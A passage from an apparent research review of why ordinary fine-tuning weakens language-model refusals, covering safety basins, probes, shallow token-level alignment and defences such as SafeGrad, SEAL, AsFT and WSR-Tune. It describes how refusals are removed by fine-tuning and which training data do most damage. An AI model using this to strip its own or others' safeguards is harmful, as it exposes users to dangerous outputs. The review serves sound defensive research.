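The timing of the drift counts against reading this as support for Springer and colleagues. In the two-weight example, y barely moves at first and then speeds up. In the Dolly run described earlier, Qwen3 8B lost most of its safety late in training, but the drift along the danger direction was fastest at the beginning. This early drift suggests that the task gradient already overlapped with the danger direction, which would explain the drift without any bending. The comparison isn't exact, because the danger direction may not be one of the directions with high Fisher information.

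The late fall in safety fits the idea of a basin, since the model drifted a good deal before its safety got much worse. Results for different amounts of Alpaca data are similar. With 3,000 examples, Qwen3 8B moved about 8 units and its safety score fell from about 5 to 3.8. With 50,000, it moved about 12 units and its score fell to −0.3. It moved one and a half times as far, but its score fell more than four times as much. If the fall were proportional to the square of the distance, it would have been only 2.25 times as large. However, the safety score may not closely track the safety loss.

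The way Wang, Zhang and colleagues built the two directions leaves open another explanation for the drift. The danger direction came from supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction from preference training. Training on Dolly is also supervised fine-tuning, so the weights might move along the danger direction partly because both share harmless effects, such as a change in the style or length of answers. A third direction, from supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, would have been a useful control. If models trained on Dolly moved just as far along that one, their drift along the danger direction would be little evidence of danger.

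The measurements did help predict which examples do harm. For each example in Dolly and Alpaca, Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculated how one gradient step on it would change the weights, and subtracted the movement in the safety direction from the movement in the danger direction. They ranked the examples by this score and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000, from the riskiest to the least risky. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 comparisons across models, datasets and danger directions. Scores calculated on Qwen3 8B also worked for Qwen3 32B, where the attack success rate ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the least risky.

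So a thousand ordinary examples can do very little damage if they are chosen well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that better data can't help. It also suggests that much of the risk can be detected from single gradient steps. But Springer and colleagues may be right that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. The scores worked best when Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculated them at weights where safety was especially sensitive to small changes, including the weights of a partly fine-tuned model. At less sensitive weights, the group ranked riskiest produced an attack success rate of only 38.4%.

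### A wide basin or a narrow one?

Peng and colleagues found that models could tolerate large random changes. In *AsFT*, a paper on a defence for fine-tuning, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "narrow safety basin" instead. They defined an *alignment direction* as the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained version, and a harmful direction as the change in weights after training on harmful examples. They then measured how far models could move in each direction and stay safe:

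| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The harmful direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the danger to a model comes from perpendicular movement, and their defence penalises it.

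The table is good evidence that the basin is much narrower on some sides than on others, but it doesn't show that the harmful direction is dangerous because it is at right angles to the alignment direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is at right angles to any given one. Yang and colleagues report an angle of about 89.96 degrees between the harmful direction and the alignment direction, and about 89.5 degrees for a random direction. Peng and colleagues moved models a long way in random directions without harming their refusals. The harmful direction must be dangerous for some other reason, most obviously that it came from training on harmful answers.

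Chen, Wei and colleagues compared several kinds of direction at the same scale, and their results reconcile the two pictures. Random directions gave a wide basin. For Qwen2.5 7B, they showed with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left refusals completely intact in more than 90% of directions. When they searched for the worst direction, a small movement destroyed all the abilities they tested. Fine-tuning fell in between. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the model in a direction with a narrower and steeper basin than a random one. The direction towards a later official version of the same model looked much like a random one, perhaps because the later version's training data were closer to the original data. Ten steps of training on harmful answers gave a direction in which refusals collapsed quickly while maths and coding survived.

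The distance that training moves a model is therefore a poor predictor of harm on its own. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found the same for the model's internal representations, which moved further when it learned a harmless task than in a harmful run that restored harmful abilities.

Knowing which directions are dangerous would help, but those directions may affect more than safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which safety training, or chat training in general, had moved the weights. Then they fine-tuned the models further and kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the improvement from maths training, and more of the harm from harmful training, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. When they removed those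 directions from training on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, maths ability and harmfulness fell together.

Any training seems to have strong effects in these directions. If so, training on ordinary tasks may change the weights along them from the first step, which casts doubt on the assumption that the task gradient initially avoids all sensitive directions. It also counts against Yang and colleagues' treatment of the alignment direction as safe. But Ponkshe and colleagues chose their directions by how far earlier training had moved the weights, not by Fisher information, so they may have missed a smaller set that matters mainly for safety.

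Without knowing the direction, a trainer can rely only on a worst-case guarantee. Chen, Wei and colleagues derive one for models with random noise added to their weights. If noisy copies of the original refuse 90% of harmful requests, noisy copies of the fine-tuned model must refuse at least

Φ(1.28 − distance/σ)

of them, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5 7B they use a σ of 0.003, and the guaranteed refusal rate then falls to 50% at a distance of about 0.004. An AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00002 is roughly 400 times as long as that, so the guarantee runs out before the end of the first step.

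## Are refusals erased by fine-tuning or overridden?

A fine-tuned model that answers a harmful request it used to refuse may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer refuse. Both explanations produce the same refusal rate, so researchers have to look inside the model. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, although some of what safety training added does seem to disappear.

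### Can the model still recognise harmful requests?

Researchers train a *linear probe* to test whether a model's internal states (its representations of the prompt at each layer and token) distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state and predicts "harmful" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Chat software adds a few tokens, known as the chat template, after the user's request to mark the start of the model's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that the model's internal state at the request's last token mostly reflects whether the request is harmful, while its state at the template's last token mostly reflects whether the model will refuse.

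To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the models' internal state in the "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it in the "refusal" direction generally left the answer at "No". A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The refusal direction may therefore do little more than make refusal-like words more probable.

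*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* applied this method to models fine-tuned on harmless data. The researchers trained probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then used the same probes on 138 fine-tuned versions. At the request's last token, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the chat template's last token, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

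For example, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at the template's last token in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. The score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, and the model answered. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model refused.

These results have limits. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request's last token. Retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models recovered only part of the separation lost at the template's last token, raising the median from 38% to 67%. The study also doesn't show that the change at this token causes refusals to weaken.

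Models may also learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones mostly before safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested three pretrained models with no safety training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored 0.91 to 0.94 on these models and 0.95 to 0.98 on the chat models built from them. Safety training seems mainly to link this existing ability to refusal. Fine-tuning could erase that link completely and leave the ability intact, so probe results after fine-tuning don't show that everything safety training taught has survived.

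Training on harmful data may change more. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, reports that this training turned the directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that training on harmful data barely affected a model's internal judgement of harm. Both findings could be right, because a probe using the old direction would still pick up about 58% of a difference that had turned by 54.4 degrees.

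### The first few words of an answer

Safety training mostly changes how answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their pretrained versions. For harmful answers to harmful requests, they calculated the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

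The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An opening like this can make even a pretrained model look safe. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase. The model had already learned from pretraining that text beginning with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

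Suppose a model starts its answers to harmful requests with an apology 98% of the time. It gives harmful content 1% of the time after an apology and 90% of the time after any other opening, so 2.8% of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning reduces the share of apologies to 30% and changes nothing else, the harmful share rises to 63%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues explain why safety training might affect only the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what it would write after one.

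When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens of an answer changed most. Six steps of fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data could weaken refusals in a similar way, because the answers in it rarely start with an apology. This fits the view of Wang, Hu and colleagues that the damage comes from the shift from restraint to ordinary answering. Protecting the first few tokens during fine-tuning might therefore preserve refusals, and Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a training loss to do that.

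### A hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts *routing*, the step that leads from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They tested the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models, and versions they had trained on a further 256 or 10,000 safety examples. The further-trained versions began with an attack success rate of zero. Five epochs of full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 85.7% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples and to 59.6% for the one with 10,000. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect.

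They also tried LoRA and a *flatness-seeking* method called ASAM. Before each step, ASAM looks for a small change in the weights that raises the task loss sharply, then uses the gradient from that worse position. This favours weights around which the task loss changes slowly. These are the results for Llama, with accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU:

| Safety training | Fine-tuning method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
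|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's only | Full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Meta's only | ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Meta's only | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| 10,000 extra examples | Full | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| 10,000 extra examples | ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| 10,000 extra examples | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

LoRA protected refusals well with 100 examples but less well with 5,000, and ASAM gave only modest protection. Every run lasted five epochs, so the runs with 5,000 examples also took fifty times as many steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra data or the extra training weakened the refusals.

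Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is hard to accept for Llama. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The learning rate for full fine-tuning was 0.00005, two and a half times the default that Kim and colleagues had blamed for safety erosion. Qwen gives better evidence that refusals are especially fragile. After 100 examples, its ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

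Guo and colleagues also dispute the idea that harmless data do damage mainly when their gradients conflict with safety. They used ranking methods from He and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Training Llama on these gave attack success rates of 52.7% to 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. They write that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but give figures only for the other two groups. Strong conflict is not necessary for refusals to collapse, but it still seems to matter, since the low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points.

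### Where do refusals lose out?

To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues used the gradients of 100 refusals to measure *sharpness*, the Fisher information in the most sensitive direction of a block of weights. Their extra safety training had reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then increased it 11.2-fold in one weight matrix in the last layer, while fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions, increased it only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning made the last stage of producing a refusal fragile.

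But the sharpening could be a result of weaker refusals instead of their cause. Suppose a model either refuses, with probability p, or complies, and a single number z determines p through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of log p is then 1 − p, and this measure of sharpness uses the square of the slope:

| Probability of refusal | Squared slope |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 |
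| 0.50 | 0.25 |

This measure of sharpness falls whenever training makes refusals more probable and rises whenever training makes them less probable. The small change for SciQ also fits this explanation, because accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness after the refusals had weakened. Measuring it during the first few training steps might show which change came first.

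Guo and colleagues next used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to score every possible next token. They compared the highest-scoring refusal token with the highest-scoring compliance token at the start of the answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal token scored higher by the final layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is the most direct evidence that compliance overrides a refusal signal that still exists.

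They then used *activation patching*, which copies the internal state at one layer from one model into the other while both process the same prompt. Copying the safe model's last-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal and compliance. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence about where the damage occurred. Only the final output step comes after the last layer, so copying that layer's state is almost the same as copying the next-token scores. Doing so would restore most of the margin even if all the damage were in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues use this swap as a ceiling for comparison with the others. In their experiments with harmful data, copying the whole state at a middle layer restored many of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, so the later layers could evidently still turn an undamaged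 state into a refusal.

Fine-tuning on harmless data probably disrupts the process that leads to refusal, and this disruption too seems to begin well before the last layer. In five of the eight models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the change at the template's last token was visible by halfway through the layers.

### Does safety have its own directions?

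A defence could protect refusals more easily if safety depended on directions in the weights that other abilities didn't use. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions by comparing how safety, harmful and maths training changed a model's weights. The main directions of change overlapped most between maths and harmful training in chat models, and between maths and safety training in models that the researchers had trained specifically on safety data. The strongest overlap ought to have been between safety and harmful training, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

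Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in the models' internal states. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes shared no more of their main directions with each other than with maths prompts. The researchers conclude that safety is "not linearly separable". This appears to contradict the probe results, since the probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones with a weighted sum.

The two findings can both be true. For example, two groups of points on a graph could both spread from −100 to 100 horizontally, with one group at a height of 0 and the other at a height of 1. The main direction of both groups is horizontal, but height separates them perfectly. Comparing their main directions could miss this difference, while a probe would find it. So Ponkshe and colleagues have good evidence that safety shares its most influential directions with other abilities, but not that a model's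 internal states fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Safety can depend on only a few directions and still share them with other tasks. Guo and colleagues found that, among the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of weights, the top one accounted for 49% of the combined Fisher information for safety, compared with 27% for SciQ. *Safety at One Shot* similarly found that a few directions account for most of the gradient from a refusal example. If maths training needs the same directions, a defence that blocks them will also interfere with learning maths.

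The flattening is a problem for theories in which safety is sharply curved when fine-tuning starts. In Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law, the growth in safety loss is proportional to the initial curvature. In the two-weight example of a path that bends, reducing that curvature from 100 to 1 cuts the safety loss at t = 1 from 0.90 to 0.009. Yet real models lost most of their refusals after training on 100 examples, in only 25 steps. The calculation with p suggests how this could happen despite a flat start. The safety loss is flat where a model refuses with probability 0.99, but it gets steeper as refusal becomes less probable, as it would towards the edge of a safety basin. The initial curvature would then be a poor guide to the damage from larger changes.

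### How cheaply can a model recover?

Refusals return with very little training. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the ASR without changing the weights, from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000.

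Guo and colleagues take both results as evidence that the model's internal representation of safety survived. The effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence, because a similar phrase worked on a pretrained Llama 2 with no safety training. Fast relearning is stronger evidence, but it needs to be compared with how fast a model learns to refuse for the first time. Bianchi and colleagues used a few hundred safety examples to make models without earlier safety training substantially less harmful. This suggests that a fine-tuned model relearns refusal faster than such models first learn it, although the experiments used different models and tests.

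*Safety at One Shot* reports recovery with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a refusal. An algorithm selected it from 256 candidates, and the researchers trained on it for ten epochs. These are the results for models that had learned to summarise dialogues from harmless data:

| Model | Original ASR | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after repair | Task score before repair | Task score after repair |
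|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 | 73.6 |

The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's service required at least that many. The choice of example mattered. A Llama 2 model that had lost its refusals through harmful training had an ASR of 16.4% after training on a refusal about malware, but 0.3% or less after training on any one of three general refusals. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and reduced performance on the task.

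A model that has just been trained to refuse may also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The main results of *Safety at One Shot* cover task performance and general ability, and Guo and colleagues tested general knowledge and reading, so neither set of results would show whether this happened. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, repairing the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples did lower its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, from 66.5% to 55.8%.

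Refusals can also be restored without retraining the model. *HyperSafe* (2026) adds a small network that uses the fine-tuned model's internal states to identify harmful prompts, which then receive a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% of its previous level on average.

An honest user doesn't have to abandon a useful model that has become less safe after fine-tuning. Training it on a few well-chosen refusals may repair it in minutes, but the user then needs to test it on harmful requests, on harmless ones that resemble them, and on the new task. The repair doesn't remove harmful knowledge, and neither did the original safety training, which mostly changed how answers begin. Further fine-tuning could expose that knowledge again, so the model needs the same tests each time it is fine-tuned.

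## Which changes to the training problem preserve refusals, and at what cost?

Someone who fine-tunes in good faith can keep most of a model's refusals by changing the training problem, though this often lowers accuracy on the new task by a few points. The methods change the data, the gradients, the set of weights that training can update, the probabilities of an answer's first words, or the finished model. Most of the evidence comes from each method's designers. When others repeated the tests, some methods lowered accuracy far more than their designers had found, and some didn't help.

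### Adding or selecting data

The simplest method mixes refusals of harmful requests into the new data, much as Bianchi and colleagues did when they first taught models to refuse. This is the penalty method in another form. With N task examples and M refusals, the total loss is proportional to

task loss + (M/N) × safety loss

so the trainer sets the penalty weight λ by choosing how many refusals to add. A hundred refusals and a thousand task examples give λ = 0.1.

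A fixed weight may be too small if the new data turn out to contain harmful examples. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 examples and 100 refusals. When 5% of the examples were harmful, adding the refusals cut the rate of harmful answers from 34.9% to 3.1%. When 25% were harmful, which meant 250 harmful answers to 100 refusals, the rate fell only from 53.8% to 37.5%.

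A trainer can instead drop the examples that do damage. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give each example a score ωᵢ and turn the scores into positive weights σᵢ(ω) that add up to 1. They then solve a problem with two levels:

minimise over ω: safety loss(θ*(ω))

where θ*(ω) minimises Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) × lossᵢ(θ)

The lower-level problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The upper-level problem is to find the weights that make the resulting model best at predicting safe answers.

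Fine-tuning again for every choice of ω would take far too long, so SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the weighted data alone and the other on the weighted data plus a set of safe answers. Suppose a harmful example has a loss of 0.6 in the first copy and 1.8 in the second. The gap suggests that the example conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers its score. A harmless recipe with a loss of 0.9 in both copies keeps its score. The trainer then keeps the highest-scoring examples and fine-tunes on them as usual.

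A version that needs less compute drops the first copy and gives an example a lower score when the other copy's loss on it is higher. This assumes that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly. If it can't, this version will also lower the recipe's score just because recipes are hard to predict.

SEAL raised the win rate by 8.5% for Llama 3 8B and 9.7% for Merlinite 7B compared with random selection. A win rate can reflect the general quality of answers as well as their safety, so these figures don't show how often the models still refused harmful requests. Shen and colleagues also found that a trainer can use one model to select data for training another, so a small model could select data for a large one.

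### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient methods keep all the data and change each training step. A-GEM, an older method for models that learn several tasks in turn, compares the task gradient g with the gradient s of the loss on stored examples, which here would be refusals. If g · s is negative, a step that helps the task would raise the safety loss, and A-GEM replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

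For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), then g · s is −1. The conflicting part of g is (0, −1), and removing it leaves (3, 0).

SafeGrad makes the same correction and then adds ρ × s, so that each step also lowers the safety loss. With ρ = 1, it follows (3, 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, the three choices have roughly these effects:

| Method | Gradient used | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
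|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (3, −1) | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| A-GEM | (3, 0) | −0.9 | 0 |
| SafeGrad, ρ = 1 | (3, 1) | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Both methods amount to a safety penalty whose weight changes at every step. A-GEM's update, (3, 0), is g + s, the same as a penalty with λ = 1 would give, and SafeGrad's, (3, 1), is g + 2s. If the conflict were twice as large, the weight would rise automatically, which is an advantage over mixing in a fixed number of refusals.

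In the original two-weight example, this correction finds the safe solution almost exactly. Training starts at the minimum of the safety loss, where the gradient is zero, so A-GEM can't detect a conflict and the first step, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves y to 0.01. A-GEM then removes every further push on y, and training ends at about (0.99, 0.01), with a safety loss of 0.005 instead of 12.5.

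Yi and colleagues' method, SafeGrad, combines this correction with the KL safety loss described earlier. Across mixtures with 5% to 25% harmful data, it reduced the Gemma model's average rate of harmful answers from 49.4% to 4.0%, while average accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. When the task was maths, the rate fell from 33.2% to 3.8% and accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.2%. In a test with only ten refusals, SafeGrad brought the rate down to 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for an ordinary loss on the same ten. The extra calculations nearly quadrupled memory use multiplied by time, from 7.3 to 27.7 gigabyte-hours.

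These experiments all included harmful examples, so they provide little evidence about harmless data. The average similarity between the two gradients was −0.16 when all the data were harmful, but 0.02 on harmless data, which means there was no conflict to remove. SafeGrad on harmless data would therefore act mostly as an ordinary KL penalty.

SafeGrad did much worse in Entesari and Fazlyab's maths test. But they started from models that already gave many harmful answers, and because SafeGrad imitates the original model, it can't be expected to make the model much safer.

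### Limiting which weights can move

Safe LoRA needs no safety data. It uses the alignment direction, which is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained version. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's change with this direction and, if they differ too much, keeps only the part of the change that lies along it.

AsFT, the defence by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, works during training instead. It minimises

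task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

where ΔW is the change in the weights and C⊥ΔW is the part of it perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues taught the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to sort news stories by topic. Averaged over datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples, AsFT reduced harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, compared with 6.8% for Safe LoRA. Accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT, 81.0% with Safe LoRA and 83.3% with neither. On the harmless dataset alone there was little to fix. The rate fell from 2.4% to 1.6% with AsFT and stayed at 2.4% with Safe LoRA.

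It is unclear what AsFT's penalty restricts. If the alignment direction is one direction among millions or billions, nearly all of any weight change is perpendicular to it, so the penalty is close to an ordinary limit on how far the weights move. This would also explain why Yang and colleagues found that penalising movement along the alignment direction did not improve safety. But they write the projection as d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ, where d is the alignment direction. If d is an invertible square matrix, this projection is the identity, so C⊥ΔW, the perpendicular part of the weight change, is always zero and the penalty has no effect. AsFT clearly had an effect in the experiments, so the penalty seems more likely to be a limit on distance.

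*Weight-space reparameterisation*, which Kim, Won and colleagues proposed, freezes combinations of weights. To see why combinations might matter, suppose that safety depends only on the sum of two weights, x + y. Freezing x alone doesn't help, because training can still change y. But if the trainer rewrites the model in terms of u = x + y and v = x − y, freezing u protects safety completely and leaves v free for the new task.

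Their method, WSR-Tune, finds such combinations for each weight matrix W:

1. It runs refusals of harmful requests through the model and collects the inputs to W as the columns of a matrix H.
2. It calculates the main directions U in which those inputs vary, from HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ.
3. It rewrites the weights as W̃ = WU, so that each number in W̃ belongs to one of these directions.
4. It measures how strongly the safety loss depends on each number in W̃ and freezes the top 10%.
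5. It trains the rest on the new task.

Finding the directions took about 10 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 39 minutes for the training.

Kim, Won and colleagues also ran several older methods. These are results for chat models after full fine-tuning on GSM8K, except that AsFT used LoRA. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and then the accuracy in maths:

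| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8%, 41.2% | 10.0%, 45.9% | 3.6%, 67.3% | 5.4%, 69.8% |
| Refusals mixed in | 13.6%, 38.4% | 5.8%, 46.6% | 6.7%, 67.7% | 8.5%, 70.9% |
| SEAL | 12.8%, 38.9% | 10.3%, 45.2% | 4.3%, 70.1% | 5.2%, 68.3% |
| AsFT | 5.3%, 19.7% | 0.9%, 28.4% | 3.7%, 71.6% | 4.8%, 36.6% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9%, 39.0% | 1.4%, 49.6% | 2.7%, 70.8% | 5.0%, 70.8% |

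WSR-Tune greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for both Llama models with little loss of accuracy. For Qwen and Gemma, the ASR was already low after ordinary fine-tuning, and the small differences between methods may be noise because each method was run with only one random seed. SEAL clearly helped only the smaller Llama model. It was designed to remove bad examples from a dataset, and a set of school maths problems may not contain any.

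AsFT halved the smaller Llama model's accuracy, as a strict limit on distance might. Yang and colleagues had reported that AsFT raised accuracy for the same model and task, from 23.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 26.0%. But their ordinary fine-tuning seems to have taught the model no maths, so even a method that prevented learning might not have lowered accuracy by comparison. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, this model solved 25.5% of the problems before training and 41.7% after it.

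The freezing may matter more than the change of coordinates. When Kim, Won and colleagues instead froze the most important 10% of Llama 2 7B's original weights, the ASR fell from 20.8% to 9.2%, which is more than four-fifths of the reduction WSR-Tune achieved. Accuracy was 40.4%, slightly higher than with WSR-Tune. The change of coordinates made a bigger difference on a Llama 2 model that they had safety-trained themselves, where the ASR was 34.0% after freezing original weights and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

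All three methods in this group fix their directions before training, so these could become outdated if Springer and colleagues are right that the sensitive directions change during training. Kim, Won and colleagues tested their fixed directions on prompts they hadn't used to choose them. The directions covered 53% of the activity from safety prompts and 36% from maths problems, so they only partly separated the two. The test was not repeated during training. However, WSR-Tune preserved refusals over three epochs with fixed directions, which suggests that they don't become outdated quickly. SafeGrad avoids the problem by recalculating the safety gradient at every step, which is also why it needs much more computation.

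### Holding the first words in place

The training loss that Qi, Panda and colleagues designed restricts changes to the first few tokens of an answer. For the token at position t of a training answer, the loss is

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(p/p₀))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the token, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant βₜ sets how tightly training must stay near the original at that position. They use 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

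The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

2/(1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ)

The multiplier starts at 1, so training begins as usual. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the multiplier is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training then almost stops raising the probability of the second to fifth tokens, while it continues to train later tokens at nearly full strength.

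These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on three harmless datasets, averaged over three runs. The original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 1.5%.

| New task | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
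| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint worked well for the first two tasks. For maths, it lowered accuracy by more than four points while preventing a rise in ASR of less than two points. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly damaged the other model in the study, Gemma 1.1 7B, so the constraint had little damage to prevent.

The method needs only the original model's probabilities for the training answers, which a trainer could calculate once in advance. It needs no refusals or pretrained model. But it also uses no harmful prompts, so it relies on the assumption that if training barely changes the openings of answers to harmless prompts, the openings of answers to harmful ones will also barely change. The results support this for Llama 2. A task that requires an unusual opening, such as a fixed code at the start of every answer, would be a harder test.

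### Steering training away from harmful weights

*Safety-aware probing* (SAP) looks ahead at each step to see whether the task is pulling the model towards harm. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, the safety loss is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests minus the loss on harmful answers to the same requests. A small step ΔW up the gradient of this loss makes the model slightly more harmful. SAP then calculates

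task loss(W + ΔW, v) − task loss(W, v)

where v is a small adjustment, called a probe, to the model's internal states in layers 11 to 20. If the difference is negative, becoming more harmful would help with the task. SAP changes v to raise the difference, calculates the task gradient with v in place, and uses that gradient to update the weights. It starts again with v at zero on the next step.

For small ΔW, the difference is proportional to the dot product of the task and safety gradients, so SAP and SafeGrad respond to the same conflict. SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, while SAP alters the internal states so that the task gradient should conflict less.

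Wu and colleagues found such a conflict on harmless data. When they trained Llama 2 on Alpaca, the direction that improved the task had a similarity above 0.3 with the harmful direction in many layers. This seems to contradict the similarity of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found. The difference may partly be because Wu and colleagues' safety loss rises whenever the model gets better at predicting harmful answers. Training on helpful answers of any kind could raise this loss without weakening refusals. The harmless data probably differed too, since Yi and colleagues' default task was classifying sentences, which gives a model little practice at writing answers.

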